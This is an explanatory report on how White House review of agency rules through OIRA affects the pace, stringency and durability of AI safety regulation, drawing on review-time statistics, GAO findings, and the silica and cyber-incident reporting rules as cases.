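# How centralized executive review affects the durability and content of AI safety rules

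## What is centralized executive review, and how does a rule pass through it?

In centralized executive review, an office that serves the head of government examines a government agency's draft rule before the agency publishes it. In the United States that office is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that also handles agencies' budgets. Congress created OIRA in 1980 to control federal paperwork, and a year later President Ronald Reagan assigned it to review agencies' rules. Every President since has kept the review in place. An agency that wants to regulate artificial intelligence in hospitals, cars or banks must normally get its draft past OIRA first, and OIRA can ask for changes, hold the draft for months or send it back.

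Centralized executive review matters because agencies write most new federal law. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,441 regulations from agencies in 2025, compared with 68 laws from Congress.

### The legal instruments

An AI safety requirement can take several legal forms, and the form has a lot to do with how easily somebody can get rid of it later. From heaviest to lightest:

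| Instrument | How it comes about | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes a bill and the President signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | Everyone within its terms | Congress passes another statute, or a court finds it unconstitutional |
| Notice-and-comment rule | An agency, using power from a statute, publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final text with reasons | Everyone the rule covers, with the force of law | The agency goes through the procedure again, a court strikes the rule down, or Congress overrides it |
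| Guidance | An agency states how it reads the law or plans to use its powers | Nobody directly, though companies tend to follow it | The agency withdraws or replaces it |
| Executive order | The President signs a numbered directive | Officials of the executive branch | The same or a later President signs another order |
| White House memorandum | The President, or an office such as OMB, sends instructions to agencies | Officials, through the chain of command | The sender or a successor replaces it |
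| Voluntary agreement | A company and a government office settle on terms | Usually nobody, in the sense that no penalty follows a breach | Either side walks away |

The middle of the ranking is approximate. An executive order binds officials more firmly than guidance binds anyone, but guidance is aimed at companies, while an order, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines it, directs officials to take or stop some action. Some statutes do let the President direct companies by order. Memoranda are formally weaker still. In *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond judged that an OMB memorandum of October 2025 had no force of law but would probably have substantial influence. That is about right for memoranda in general, because an official who ignores one breaks no statute but still has to answer to the people who sent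 it.

Rules are harder to undo than executive orders. On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda with a single signature. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists them, including Order 14110, President Joe Biden's main order on AI. To repeal a rule, an agency ordinarily has to publish a proposal, take comments, and give reasons that a court will accept. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides a shortcut, letting Congress and the President cancel a recent rule by simple majority. The October 2025 memorandum also urged agencies to use a "good cause" exception to skip public comment when they repeal rules they now consider unlawful. According to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025), some scholars seriously doubt that this is legal.

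OIRA's review covers agency rules and much agency guidance, but not statutes, executive orders or White House memoranda. Its purpose is to bring agencies into line with the President, so policies the President makes personally do not need it.

### The first pass: a proposed rule

Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in September 1993, still governs the procedure. Two documents describe it best. *Executive Order #12866*, from ASPE, a policy office in the health department, contains the order's text. *Federal Rulemaking*, from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, describes the practice up to 2011.

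Suppose the health department drafts a rule that would make hospitals test diagnostic AI before they use it on patients. The department first sends OIRA a list of the rules it is planning and marks the ones it considers "significant". OIRA has ten working days to disagree. A rule is significant if it may do any of the following:

- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or do material harm to a sector, to jobs, to public health or safety, and so on;
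- clash with what another agency is doing or planning;
- materially change the budgetary effect of benefits, grants, fees or loans;
- raise a new legal or policy question.

The hospital rule might cost $20 million a year and still qualify under the last of these criteria. Most AI rules would, since most questions about AI regulation are new. OIRA also broadened that criterion in 2025. Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, wrote in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* that the office would read it together with the "major questions doctrine", under which the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Clark also warned agencies not to assume that OIRA would agree when they label a rule "nonsignificant".

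For a significant rule, the department must send the draft text, an explanation of why the country needs the rule, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule meets the $100 million criterion, the department must also quantify the costs and benefits as far as it can, do the same for realistic alternatives (including steps short of regulation), and explain why it prefers its own choice. Under Clinton's order, agencies are to choose the approach with the largest net benefit unless a statute requires a different one, and to count benefits even when they are hard to measure.

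At OIRA, the draft goes to the desk officer who follows that agency's work. The desk officer consults the budget examiners at OMB, and the review can't end until the examiners sign off. An economist joins if the rule is expensive. OIRA may also send the draft to other interested departments and White House offices, such as the one for science and technology. Clark instructed that all communication between agencies about the draft should go through OIRA during the review. So if the Commerce Department thinks the hospital rule will hurt software exporters, the health department hears about it through OIRA.

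Any company or advocacy group can also ask OIRA for a meeting about a rule under review. The rule's public page has a link for requesting one, as in OIRA's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* for a proposed fee on foreign students' work permits. Only OIRA's administrator or a named deputy may take oral comments from people outside the executive branch. OIRA must invite the agency to the meeting, forward any papers to the agency within ten working days, and publish the date, participants and subject.

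OIRA has 90 calendar days to review a proposed or final rule, and ten working days for anything earlier, such as a notice issued only to ask the public questions. OMB's director can extend the review once, by up to 30 days. The agency head can also request an extension, and the order sets no maximum length for it. According to the Congressional Research Service, agency officials said that OIRA sometimes asks them to withdraw a draft and submit it again, which restarts the count. OIRA's analysts also see some drafts informally before the agency submits them, and that time does not count toward the limit. OIRA has defended this early review as useful to both sides, because an agency is more willing to change its text before it has become attached to it.

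A review can end in four main ways.

**Cleared without change.** The text that leaves OIRA is identical to the text that arrived.

**Cleared with changes.** Something in the text is different, whatever it was and whoever asked for it.

**Withdrawn.** The agency takes the draft back, perhaps to resubmit it and perhaps for good.

OIRA can return the draft with a letter explaining why. Its listed grounds include poor analysis, a standard that the analysis does not justify, and inconsistency with the President's policies and priorities. The same procedure therefore covers both technical and political objections.

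The Congressional Research Service reports the outcomes of OIRA reviews for each year from 1994 to 2010. The share of drafts cleared unchanged fell from 53.4% in 1994 to 14.1% in 2010, while the share cleared with changes rose from 37.3% to 78.7%. The second category includes punctuation fixes and revisions that the agency thought of itself, so its growth doesn't establish a steady rise in White House influence. Returns stayed below 1% in every year except 2001, when they reached 2.6%. Withdrawals usually ran between 3% and 8%, but jumped to 22% in 2001 and 10.4% in 2009, the two years in that period when a new President took office and the new White House told agencies to pull back unfinished rules.

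OIRA has no formal veto. If an agency head disagrees with a return, the dispute can go up to the Vice President and the President, and Clinton's order lets an agency publish a rule if the time limit passes without a return. But agencies very rarely publish a rule that OIRA has returned, or ignore its substantive suggestions. OMB also reviews their budget requests, which probably makes them more willing to comply. Outsiders cannot enforce the deadline in court, because the order creates no legally enforceable rights.

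### The second pass: the final rule

Once OIRA clears the proposal, the department publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and opens it to public comment, usually for at least 60 days. Hospitals, software companies and patients' groups send comments. The department reads them, revises the rule and drafts its responses.

The final rule then goes back to OIRA, where the desk officer reviews it. Other agencies can object again, outsiders can ask for new meetings, and the same four outcomes are possible. The limit is again 90 days, or 45 if OIRA has already reviewed the same information and nothing material has changed. Two full reviews can take 180 days within the ordinary limits, or 240 if OMB's director extends both, not counting the agency's own work and the comment period.

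OIRA's lists show one rule that was apparently submitted for review twice. In July 2026, OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) included a proposed Census Bureau rule, received on June 25, on who counts as a resident and which demographic questions the census may ask. OIRA received a draft with the same identification number on December 3, about five months later. Its title no longer included the word "proposed," so it is most likely the final version.

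After publishing a rule, the agency must tell the public what changed between the draft it sent to OIRA and the published text, and which of those changes OIRA suggested. OIRA must release the documents it exchanged with the agency. Researchers depend on these disclosures to study the effects of review.

### What is waiting at OIRA

OIRA publishes the queue and updates it daily. In early December 2026, OIRA's *Executive Order Review Search Results* had 187 entries, the newest from December 4. The entries cover subjects such as emission limits for engines, Medicare payment rates, retailer fraud in the food stamp programme, and stablecoin issuers. About two dozen come from independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which did not have to submit their rules until an order of February 2025 required it.

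Several entries in OIRA's queue are not rules. Five from the Food and Drug Administration are marked "draft guidance for industry", including one about caffeine labels. The queue also includes a joint policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission white paper on mass-produced fusion machines, and a Justice Department "Dear Colleague" letter on discrimination law. Clinton's 1993 executive order defined a reviewable action as one that issues a rule or is expected to lead to one, and did not mention guidance. Clark's 2025 instructions expressly include guidance, wherever the agency publishes it. An agency that avoids rulemaking and instead issues a statement of expectations to AI developers may therefore still have to submit that statement to OIRA.

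None of the 187 drafts on the list, which come from across the federal government, has "artificial intelligence" in its title. Titles are only a rough guide, since a rule on medical data or investment advisers' records could contain AI provisions.

As of December 4, 41 of the 187 drafts had been at OIRA for more than 90 days, and 28 for more than 120. The oldest, a Social Security Administration draft to rescind an earlier change, had arrived more than sixteen months earlier, on July 18, 2025. Some repeals therefore wait a long time even under an administration that favors repeal. These figures do not give a typical review time, because slow drafts accumulate in the queue while quick ones leave it. Some agencies may also have asked for the extra months themselves. The figures do show that the 90-day limit does not reliably end a review.

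### From Reagan's order to the ten-for-one rule

Presidents were reviewing agencies' rules before Reagan took office. Rudalevige (2017), in *Beyond Structure and Process*, used archives to trace the practice to Richard Nixon's "Quality of Life Review" of 1971. Nixon's budget office asked agencies to circulate draft rules on the environment, consumer protection, and health and safety, with a comparison of costs and benefits. In practice, it applied this requirement almost entirely to the new Environmental Protection Agency. Jim Tozzi, who ran the reviews, later conceded this and said the office had only five people for the work. Gerald Ford then required statements on inflation, and Jimmy Carter required an economic analysis for rules with a $100 million impact. Carter's reviewers submitted their criticisms during the public comment period, so anyone could read them.

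After Reagan issued Executive Order 12291 in February 1981, agencies had to send every draft rule to OMB before publication, and OMB could hold a rule until the agency had answered its concerns. The order did not require disclosure of what OMB had said. It barred agencies from regulating unless the benefits to society "outweigh" the costs, and required them to choose the option with the least net cost. OIRA reviewed nearly 2,800 rules in the first year. In 1985 Reagan added Order 12498, which made agencies submit an annual programme of planned rules so that OIRA could intervene early in a rule's development.

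Members of Congress objected that OIRA was taking over decisions that statutes had given to agencies, and critics saw it as a back channel for industry. In 1985 five House committee chairmen filed a brief in a lawsuit over a workplace standard for ethylene oxide, a hospital sterilizer and suspected carcinogen. The Labor Department had reportedly dropped the standard at OMB's request. Congress let OIRA's separate funding authority lapse in 1983 and renewed it in 1986 only after requiring Senate confirmation of OIRA's administrator.

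Clinton's Order 12866 kept centralized review but addressed many of the complaints about it. The order required benefits to "justify" costs, a lower bar than "outweigh", and gave OIRA a deadline and the disclosure duties described above. Its most important change was to limit review to significant rules, and the number reviewed each year fell from between 2,000 and 3,000 to between 500 and about 700. George W. Bush's OIRA used the same order more aggressively, sending more return letters and examining the economics more closely, and Barack Obama reaffirmed the order's principles in 2011. The order sets the steps of review, but how hard OIRA presses agencies depends a good deal on who is President.

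Biden's Order 14094, of April 2023, made moderate changes to the review process. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094* records that it raised the economic threshold from $100 million to $200 million a year, which freed some mid-sized rules from that criterion. Supporters cared more about its other provisions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* credits the order with starting new systems for public participation and substantially updating the government's guide to cost-benefit analysis. Trump revoked it in the same document as Biden's AI order. The threshold went back to $100 million, and the old cost-benefit guide came back too.

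Order 14192, which Trump issued on January 31, 2025, requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for each new one, up from two under his first administration. The Center for Progressive Reform, a critic, pointed out that this lets OMB's director block any part of an agency's agenda, since the director decides each agency's cost allowance and which rules are exempt. Order 14192 supplements Order 12866 without replacing it. The October 2025 memorandum then made the length of review depend openly, for the first time, on whether a rule adds or removes regulation. According to Dobkin and colleagues, it cut the maximum review time from 120 days to 28 for a deregulatory action that rests on a factual record, and to 14 for the repeal of a rule that is unlawful on its face.

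Pre-publication review with a cost-benefit test, the core of the system, has lasted since 1981 under both parties, even though it rests on executive orders that any President can quickly revoke. *The Durability of Regulatory Oversight* (2020) offers an explanation: every President faces a principal-agent problem, in which the person in charge depends on subordinates who have their own aims and better information. Dozens of agencies issue rules in the President's name, and the President uses OIRA to find out what they are doing and change it. Its career staff also know things that a new White House does not. Rudalevige adds that OIRA's formal place in the executive branch would not have been enough without staff, expertise, a reputation, and the leverage of working alongside the people who decide on budgets.

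This seems broadly right, and it fits the amendments, in which each President adjusted the thresholds but kept the review. However, it explains why the review lasts and little about the rules that go through it. Because the review helps every President control the agencies, it is as useful for undoing a predecessor's rules as for writing new ones.

### Pace, stringency and durability

Review could change an AI safety rule's pace, stringency, and durability. Pace is the time from draft to binding rule. Stringency is how much the rule demands, which depends on whom it covers, what they must do, by when, and the penalty for noncompliance. Durability is how long the main requirements stay in force, especially after a change of President.

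Review can affect a rule's analysis, timing and content, and these effects interact, so the overall effect is hard to predict from the procedure alone. A year spent on better analysis may make a rule easier to defend in court, but it may also delay completion until the end of a presidential term, when Congress can cancel the rule most easily. A rule that OIRA has softened may protect fewer people but also provoke less opposition, and so last longer than a stricter one.

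## Does review slow rules down?

OIRA takes about two and a half months on average to review a draft, and a significant rule normally goes through review twice. The two reviews are a modest part of the several years an important rule usually takes, although OIRA has held a few drafts for more than two years. Only the delay from formal review can be measured. OIRA's staff may also press for changes for months before an agency submits a draft, and an agency that expects trouble may never start writing the rule.

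### Days under formal review

Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, tabulated the average length of reviews since 1991. Crews writes for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, but the figures come from OIRA's own database. A selection:

| Year | Drafts reviewed | Average days per review |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2,523 | 29 |
| 1994 | 831 | 31 |
| 2000 | 582 | 62 |
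| 2009 | 595 | 39 |
| 2011 | 740 | 58 |
| 2012 | 424 | 79 |
| 2013 | 418 | 137 |
| 2014 | 452 | 127 |
| 2017 | 237 | 68 |
| 2021 | 503 | 59 |
| 2024 | 554 | 81 |
| 2025 | 449 | 78 |

Reviews now take more than twice as long as in the early 1990s, though OIRA reviews far fewer drafts. The timing doesn't fit very well with the obvious explanation, Clinton's 1993 order, which limited review to significant rules and so left OIRA with the harder ones. In 1994, the first full year under the order, reviews still averaged only 31 days, and the average didn't double until 2000.

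In 2025, OIRA took an average of 40 days to review drafts that met the $100 million criterion and 89 days to review other significant drafts. It has reviewed the expensive drafts faster in most years since 1996, perhaps because they are more often White House priorities or because it has already seen them informally. The hospital AI rule imagined earlier, at $20 million a year, would be in the slower group, and two reviews at the 2025 average would take about six months.

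Delays were worst from 2012 to 2014. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, commissioned the consultant Curtis Copeland to investigate the causes. Copeland combined OIRA's data with anonymous interviews of senior officials at 11 agencies and departments. ACUS's *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013), which draws on that work, reports that reviews averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. The number of reviews that exceeded the 90-day limit rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*, a summary of the study by the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group.

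The officials gave several reasons for the delays. Some said that people in the White House did not want costly or controversial rules to come out in an election year. Others said that consultation with other agencies had slowed, or that OIRA kept drafts because it was reluctant to send return letters. Several former OIRA officials cited a loss of staff. The Washington Post separately interviewed seven current and former administration officials, who described politically motivated delays of up to a year.

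In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Batkins disagreed that anyone had stopped rules on purpose, but also noted that 84% of the drafts at OIRA in October 2012 had been there for more than 90 days. The interviews are evidence of a political motive, but they can't show how much of the delay that motive caused, because the loss of staff would have slowed reviews in any year.

The 2013 peak also makes OIRA look slower than it was by then. A review enters the average only when it ends, so the average jumps when OIRA clears old drafts. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014) instead counted the drafts still waiting. Between June 2013, when a new administrator took over, and March 2014, the total fell from 141 to 105, and the number that had waited more than a year fell from 38 to 21. Fourteen of the remaining drafts had waited more than two years, and one of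 them, a proposal to make companies report on nanoscale materials, had waited more than three.

Copeland's sources were probably right about staffing. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) analyzed more than 22,000 reviews and found that they took longer when OIRA had too few people and too much work. Politics also affected the length, but the President was less able to speed up the White House's priority rules when OIRA was short of capacity. An AI safety rule could therefore wait behind other drafts even with the President's full support. OIRA's workload now includes rules from independent agencies, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) puts the average review of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule at 70 days.

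Bolton and colleagues found that extra work lengthened reviews, but a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University found that it shortened them. *Empirical Tests for Midnight Regulations and Their Effect on OIRA Review Time* looks at "midnight" periods, the last months of an outgoing President's term, when agencies hurry to finish their work. Agencies submitted about 7% more economically significant rules (those that meet the $100 million criterion) in these periods, and each additional one shortened the average review by about half a day. Both findings may be right. A permanent shortage of staff leaves drafts waiting, but OIRA may read faster when a presidency is about to end, because nobody can extend that deadline.

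The midnight effect is small. From 1994 to 2008, OIRA reviewed between 6 and 11 economically significant drafts in an average month. A 7% rise adds less than one draft a month, which would shorten reviews by less than half a day. The surge itself is real but uneven. Using twenty years of agencies' reports, O'Connell (2008) found in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* that many agencies completed more rules in the last quarter of a presidency. Cabinet departments as a group, however, finished slightly more after the 1994 congressional election than in Clinton's last months.

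OIRA also does not appear to rush its reviews of final rules during presidential transitions. Public Citizen's *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (2016) compared review times for economically significant final rules that OIRA cleared in the transitions of 2000 and 2008 with those for rules it cleared at other times from 1999 to 2015. Reviews averaged 47 days during the transitions and 48 days at other times. In 2000, transition reviews took longer, averaging 50 days compared with 39 earlier in the year. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation and was defending midnight rules, but the comparison is easy to check.

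### Before the clock starts

All these figures count from the day OIRA formally receives a draft, when the important work may already be over. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in 2003 that OIRA had said it could have its greatest influence during informal review, before the agency submits the draft. GAO also found that some formal reviews lasted as little as one day after weeks or months of informal review. The watchdog group POGO later quoted that finding in a letter on transparency.

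Copeland's interviews ten years later suggest that the practice had grown. According to the Center for Effective Government, some officials said they needed OIRA's permission to submit a rule, and that OIRA sometimes withheld it until they had made every change it wanted. Delays of several months were common, and one lasted over a year. Rules with statutory or court deadlines were not exempt. Some agencies' leaders refused to take part in informal reviews because the public would never see the resulting changes.

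Nobody has measured the average length of informal review, which makes the formal statistics less reliable too. If OIRA reads more of a rule before formal submission, the official average review time falls even though the rule comes out no sooner. Some economically significant rules in Copeland's study cleared OIRA within a day or two, probably too little time to read a draft that may run to hundreds of pages. A short review on OIRA's website can therefore mean either that the rule was easy or that the argument took place earlier. ACUS recommended that agencies, not OIRA, decide when to submit a draft, and that the 90-day review period start then.

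### Rules that agencies never write

Because its staff is limited, an agency may not want to spend three years on a rule that OIRA will probably block. If so, the largest delay would not appear in OIRA's records, because the agency would have nothing to submit. Agencies might also divide an expensive rule into several cheaper ones in the hope that OIRA would overlook them, which Cohen called plausible in *OIRA Avoidance*.

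Acs and Cameron (2013), in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect...*, tested both ideas. For each two-year Congress from 1995 to 2010, they counted the new rules started by each of 18 executive agencies and seven independent commissions. OIRA reviewed the executive agencies' rules but did not review the commissions' rules at the time. They also calculated each agency's audit rate, the share of its more important rules that OIRA had reviewed. If review deters agencies, a higher audit rate should go with fewer economically significant rules. If agencies split rules, a higher audit rate should also go with more small rules.

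The main difficulty is that the President who decides how tough OIRA will be also appoints the heads of the agencies. Under George W. Bush, OIRA concentrated on agencies with a liberal reputation, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but Bush also chose the EPA's head. If the EPA had written fewer rules, either OIRA's review or Bush's choice of head could have been the cause.

Comparing departments with independent commissions partly separates the effect of review from that of appointments, because Presidents appointed the commissions' members but OIRA didn't review their rules. A change that also appears in the commissions must have some cause other than review. Acs and Cameron used this reasoning to attribute a drop in smaller rules under Bush to appointments. The method assumes that a President's appointees have the same influence over rulemaking in a commission as in a department,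 which is doubtful because Presidents could not freely dismiss most commissioners.

They found no evidence that heavier review deterred agencies from starting economically significant rules. The evidence on splitting was mixed. Heavily reviewed agencies started more small rules, as the theory predicts, but not significantly fewer expensive ones. The link with small rules was also no longer statistically significant when they excluded rules with legal deadlines.

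These results count against the idea that a tough OIRA sharply reduces the number of big rules, but they don't exclude a moderate effect. The average agency in the data started only two economically significant rules per Congress, and the main estimate of deterrence was negative but smaller than its standard error, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. The models also give every agency its own baseline, which would absorb any deterrent effect of review that is the same under every President. Acs and Cameron warn that counting rules doesn't measure their content. If an agency cuts a rule's cost from $500 million to $300 million before OIRA review, it still counts as one economically significant rule.

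Splitting is only one way around OIRA. The legal scholar Jennifer Nou, whose work Acs and Cameron discuss, describes others. Agencies can make policy in a form that OIRA doesn't review or that takes more effort to review. They can also hold rules until the last days of an administration, when OIRA is too busy or distracted to resist. Acs and Cameron did not test for timing, and their data cover rules, not guidance, so their study can't confirm or rule out most of Nou's account.

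Both strategies now look less attractive, because OIRA has expressly claimed authority to review guidance since 2025 and a rule issued at the end of a term is easier for the next Congress to cancel. An agency that wants to set expectations for AI developers quickly has fewer ways to do so without going through the White House than it had in 2013.

### Silica dust and cyber incidents

Workers who cut stone or concrete breathe in silica dust, which scars the lungs and can cause cancer. In early 2011, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, sent OIRA a proposal for a stricter exposure limit. The draft stayed there for more than two and a half years, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Weak Tea and Wide of the Mark*. This was only the first review, so employers and unions could not formally comment on the proposal during that time.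 Sources told The Washington Post that the silica rule was among those the White House had delayed before the 2012 election.

OSHA issued the final silica rule in 2016, five years after it first submitted the proposal to OIRA, whose review of the proposal took about half of that time. Critics of OIRA often cite the silica rule because it is an extreme case, but it shows that the 90-day limit does little to prevent delay when the White House does not want to decide.

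The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), the closest existing model for AI incident reporting, has had a different history. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. As enacted, the statute gave CISA two years to publish a proposed rule and another eighteen months to finish it. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, so the final rule was due in October 2025.

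OIRA received the current draft on October 1, 2026, about a year after that deadline, and was still reviewing it in early December. The 90-day review period ends on December 30. If OIRA uses all of it, this review will account for three months of the four years and nine months since Congress passed the law. Nobody outside the government knows how much of the earlier time went into informal talks with OIRA, but most of the delay so far came before formal review of the final draft began.

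A rule on AI incidents would have to settle much the same questions as CIRCIA: which companies must report, what counts as an incident, and how soon the report is due. Congress passed CIRCIA eight months before ChatGPT came out. An AI rule that took as long would need definitions that still made sense after several generations of models.

### Review as part of the total

CIRCIA is fairly typical in that formal review is a small part of a long process. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, combined Copeland's figures with data from Public Citizen for five years between 2002 and 2012. An economically significant rule took about two and a half years from its first appearance in the government's list of planned rules, and almost four at the EPA. Formal review took up 3% to 9% of the total time, with an average of 5.8%.

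That average is probably too low. 5.8% of two and a half years is 53 days, about the length of one review, but a rule that goes through notice and comment normally has two. Counting both reviews raises the share to roughly 12%. The five years also leave out 2013 and 2014, when reviews were slowest. Even so, formal review would account for well under a quarter of the time in most cases.

The rest has several causes, and Legal Planet found no hard evidence on how much each contributes. Some rules need new data and difficult technical judgments. Agencies write long explanations because they expect companies to sue, and they negotiate with members of Congress, industry and each other. OIRA also contributes, since an agency that expects a hard review will spend longer preparing its economic analysis, and that preparation is counted in the statistics as the agency's time.

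The total time to complete a rule has also grown. According to Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016), economically significant rules completed in 2015 had taken 3.4 years on average, the longest in data going back to 1996, and those completed in the first part of 2016 had taken 3.8. Public Citizen blames the requirements that successive Congresses and Presidents have added to rulemaking. Average review times fell from 127 days in 2014 to 80 in 2016, so slower reviews at the time can't be the whole explanation. But some of these rules had probably waited at OIRA as proposals in 2012 or 2013.

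### The case for taking the time

Defenders of review argue that it takes time the government would otherwise spend later on correcting mistakes and settling disputes between agencies. ACUS criticized the delays of 2012 and 2013 but supported review in principle, because it lets other agencies comment before a rule comes out and resolves conflicts between rules. This matters for AI because a health regulator, a consumer regulator and the Commerce Department may all have a say over the same model. If two agencies defined a reportable incident differently, companies would have to work out which definition to follow.

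Consultation also gives agencies with their own interests a kind of veto. Legal Planet's example is the Pentagon, which is responsible for some of the country's worst hazardous waste sites, so it tends to resist rules that make cleaning them up more expensive.

There is little evidence on whether longer reviews lead to fewer errors. The Mercatus paper warns that if review improves rules, hurried reviews could let poor ones through, but it does not test whether review improves them. Better analysis also seems unlikely to explain the longest delays. Checking a cost estimate does not take two years, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center took the drafts that had waited that long as a sign of conflicts with the President's policy that were hard to resolve. The benefits of coordination may well justify a moderate delay, but a two-year hold more likely means that nobody wants to approve the rule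 or take responsibility for rejecting it.

To address such holds, ACUS proposed that if OIRA cannot finish a review within a reasonable time, and in any event within 180 days, it should either tell the public why or return the rule to the agency. ACUS also asked for more staff at OIRA, or staff on loan from the agencies. Under the 180-day limit, OIRA would have had to explain the silica delay or return the proposal before the end of 2011.

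## Does review make rules weaker?

Review probably makes rules weaker on balance, though OIRA makes substantial changes to far fewer rules than its own statistics suggest. The best evidence comes from Congress's auditors, who closely read 85 drafts from health, safety and environmental agencies and found that OIRA had significantly affected 25. Most of the changes to requirements delayed them, narrowed them or made them more flexible. Larger studies have since measured how much of a rule's text changes at OIRA, but not whether the changes make the rule stricter or looser.

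A weaker rule is not always a worse one. OIRA changed a rule for power stations in a way that cut its cost by about half and its benefit by about a sixth. An economist may call such a change an improvement, while an environmental group may call it a retreat.

### What "cleared with changes" covers

The obvious place to look is OIRA's record of outcomes, which Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* compiles by year. Three of those years:

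| Outcome | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared with changes | 428 | 506 | 325 |
| Cleared without change | 16 | 36 | 23 |
| Withdrawn | 27 | 21 | 86 |
| Returned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| All reviews | 475 | 575 | 450 |

In 2025, 71 of the 86 withdrawals came in January, when the presidency changed hands. From February onward, OIRA cleared 86% of drafts with changes.

These figures are a poor measure of strictness because a corrected comma counts the same as a deleted requirement. The share of drafts cleared with changes was 90% in 2019 under Trump and 88% in 2023 under Biden, although they wanted nearly opposite things from regulators. Some drafts repeal or loosen existing rules, so changing them may preserve a protection.

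Ballotpedia lists no returns for any year from 2017 to 2025. That doesn't show that OIRA blocked no drafts in those years, because it can also block a draft by holding on to it.

### What the auditors found in 85 drafts

Finding out what OIRA changed requires reading the files. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) started with the 642 reviews that OIRA completed between July 2001 and June 2002. It excluded drafts that OIRA had cleared unchanged and focused on nine health, safety and environmental agencies or offices, each with at least five drafts that had been changed, returned or withdrawn, which left 85 drafts. The auditors read the records and interviewed agency officials to determine what OIRA had asked for in each case.

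OIRA's database listed 71 of the 85 drafts as changed. In 17 of these, OIRA's suggestions had altered the rule's scope, impact or estimated costs and benefits, which GAO counted as a significant change. In 34, OIRA had affected only the explanatory text, for example by asking the agency to justify a choice or invite comments on it. In the other 20, it had suggested trivial edits or none. OIRA also returned seven drafts on substantive grounds, and an agency withdrew one at OIRA's request, which brought the total significantly affected to 25, or 29%. The Congressional Research Service later put the share at more than a third, higher than GAO's count.

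Even 29% is too high as a share of all drafts submitted, because the sample left out every draft that OIRA cleared unchanged. If the nine agencies had the same share of unchanged drafts as the rest of the government, OIRA significantly affected about 18% of the drafts they submitted. The 25 also count a Federal Aviation Administration rule on repair stations twice, first as a withdrawal and then as a return. The agency resubmitted it on the day of the return without revising it, and OIRA cleared it unchanged ten days later.

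However, the auditors probably missed some of OIRA's influence. Agencies did not have to disclose what OIRA changed during informal review, and they clearly identified OIRA's suggestions in their files for only about 62% of the rules where the order required it.

Most of the significant changes that the auditors did find loosened the rules. Fourteen of the 17 significantly changed drafts came from the EPA. In six of these, OIRA's main effect was to delay or remove requirements. For example, the EPA took manganese off a list of hazardous waste constituents, gave states more time to report two types of emissions, and dropped boats and motorcycles from a proposal on engine emissions. In four more, OIRA persuaded the EPA to allow cheaper or more flexible ways to comply. In three others, the changes involved the economic analysis.

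Two of the remaining drafts dealt with compensation for farmers during animal disease outbreaks, and OMB got the payments reduced. An official at the responsible agency warned that one of the cuts could make foot-and-mouth disease harder to eradicate.

Review sometimes improved the case for a rule. When the EPA later covered the boats and motorcycles in a separate proposal, OIRA's comments led it to lower its estimate of manufacturers' annual costs by $4 million and raise its estimate of the public's fuel savings by $4.3 million. OIRA also had the road safety agency, NHTSA, add information on the benefits of tire pressure monitors, including shorter stopping distances and longer tire life.

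A rule can also become weaker during review without OIRA causing the change. While OIRA was reviewing a draft rule on air pollution from metal furniture coating, the EPA reanalyzed the industry's data and relaxed the emission limits on its own initiative. Someone who only compared the text before and after review would have attributed the change to OIRA.

Agencies usually revised returned rules rather than abandoning them. By May 2003, five of the seven returned rules had cleared a second review and been published. The EPA had not resubmitted one of the other two, on water quality standards for Indian country, which OIRA had returned partly because the EPA had not quantified costs and benefits. In January 2025, the Biden administration withdrew a proposal on the same subject, water quality standards for Indian reservations, according to *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*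 (Graham and Noe, 2026).

OIRA's effect varied widely between agencies. It significantly affected 20 of 36 drafts from the aviation agency and the EPA's air and water offices, but only 5 of 49 from all other agencies and offices. These 5 included none of the nine drafts from the Food and Drug Administration and two of the seven from NHTSA, the agencies that would write many of the safety rules for AI in medicine and cars. The numbers are small and more than twenty years old, but they are a reason not to assume that OIRA would treat an AI rule the way it treated the EPA's rules.

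Cost does not explain the pattern. OIRA significantly affected 36% of the economically significant drafts and 28% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A looser rule with larger net benefits

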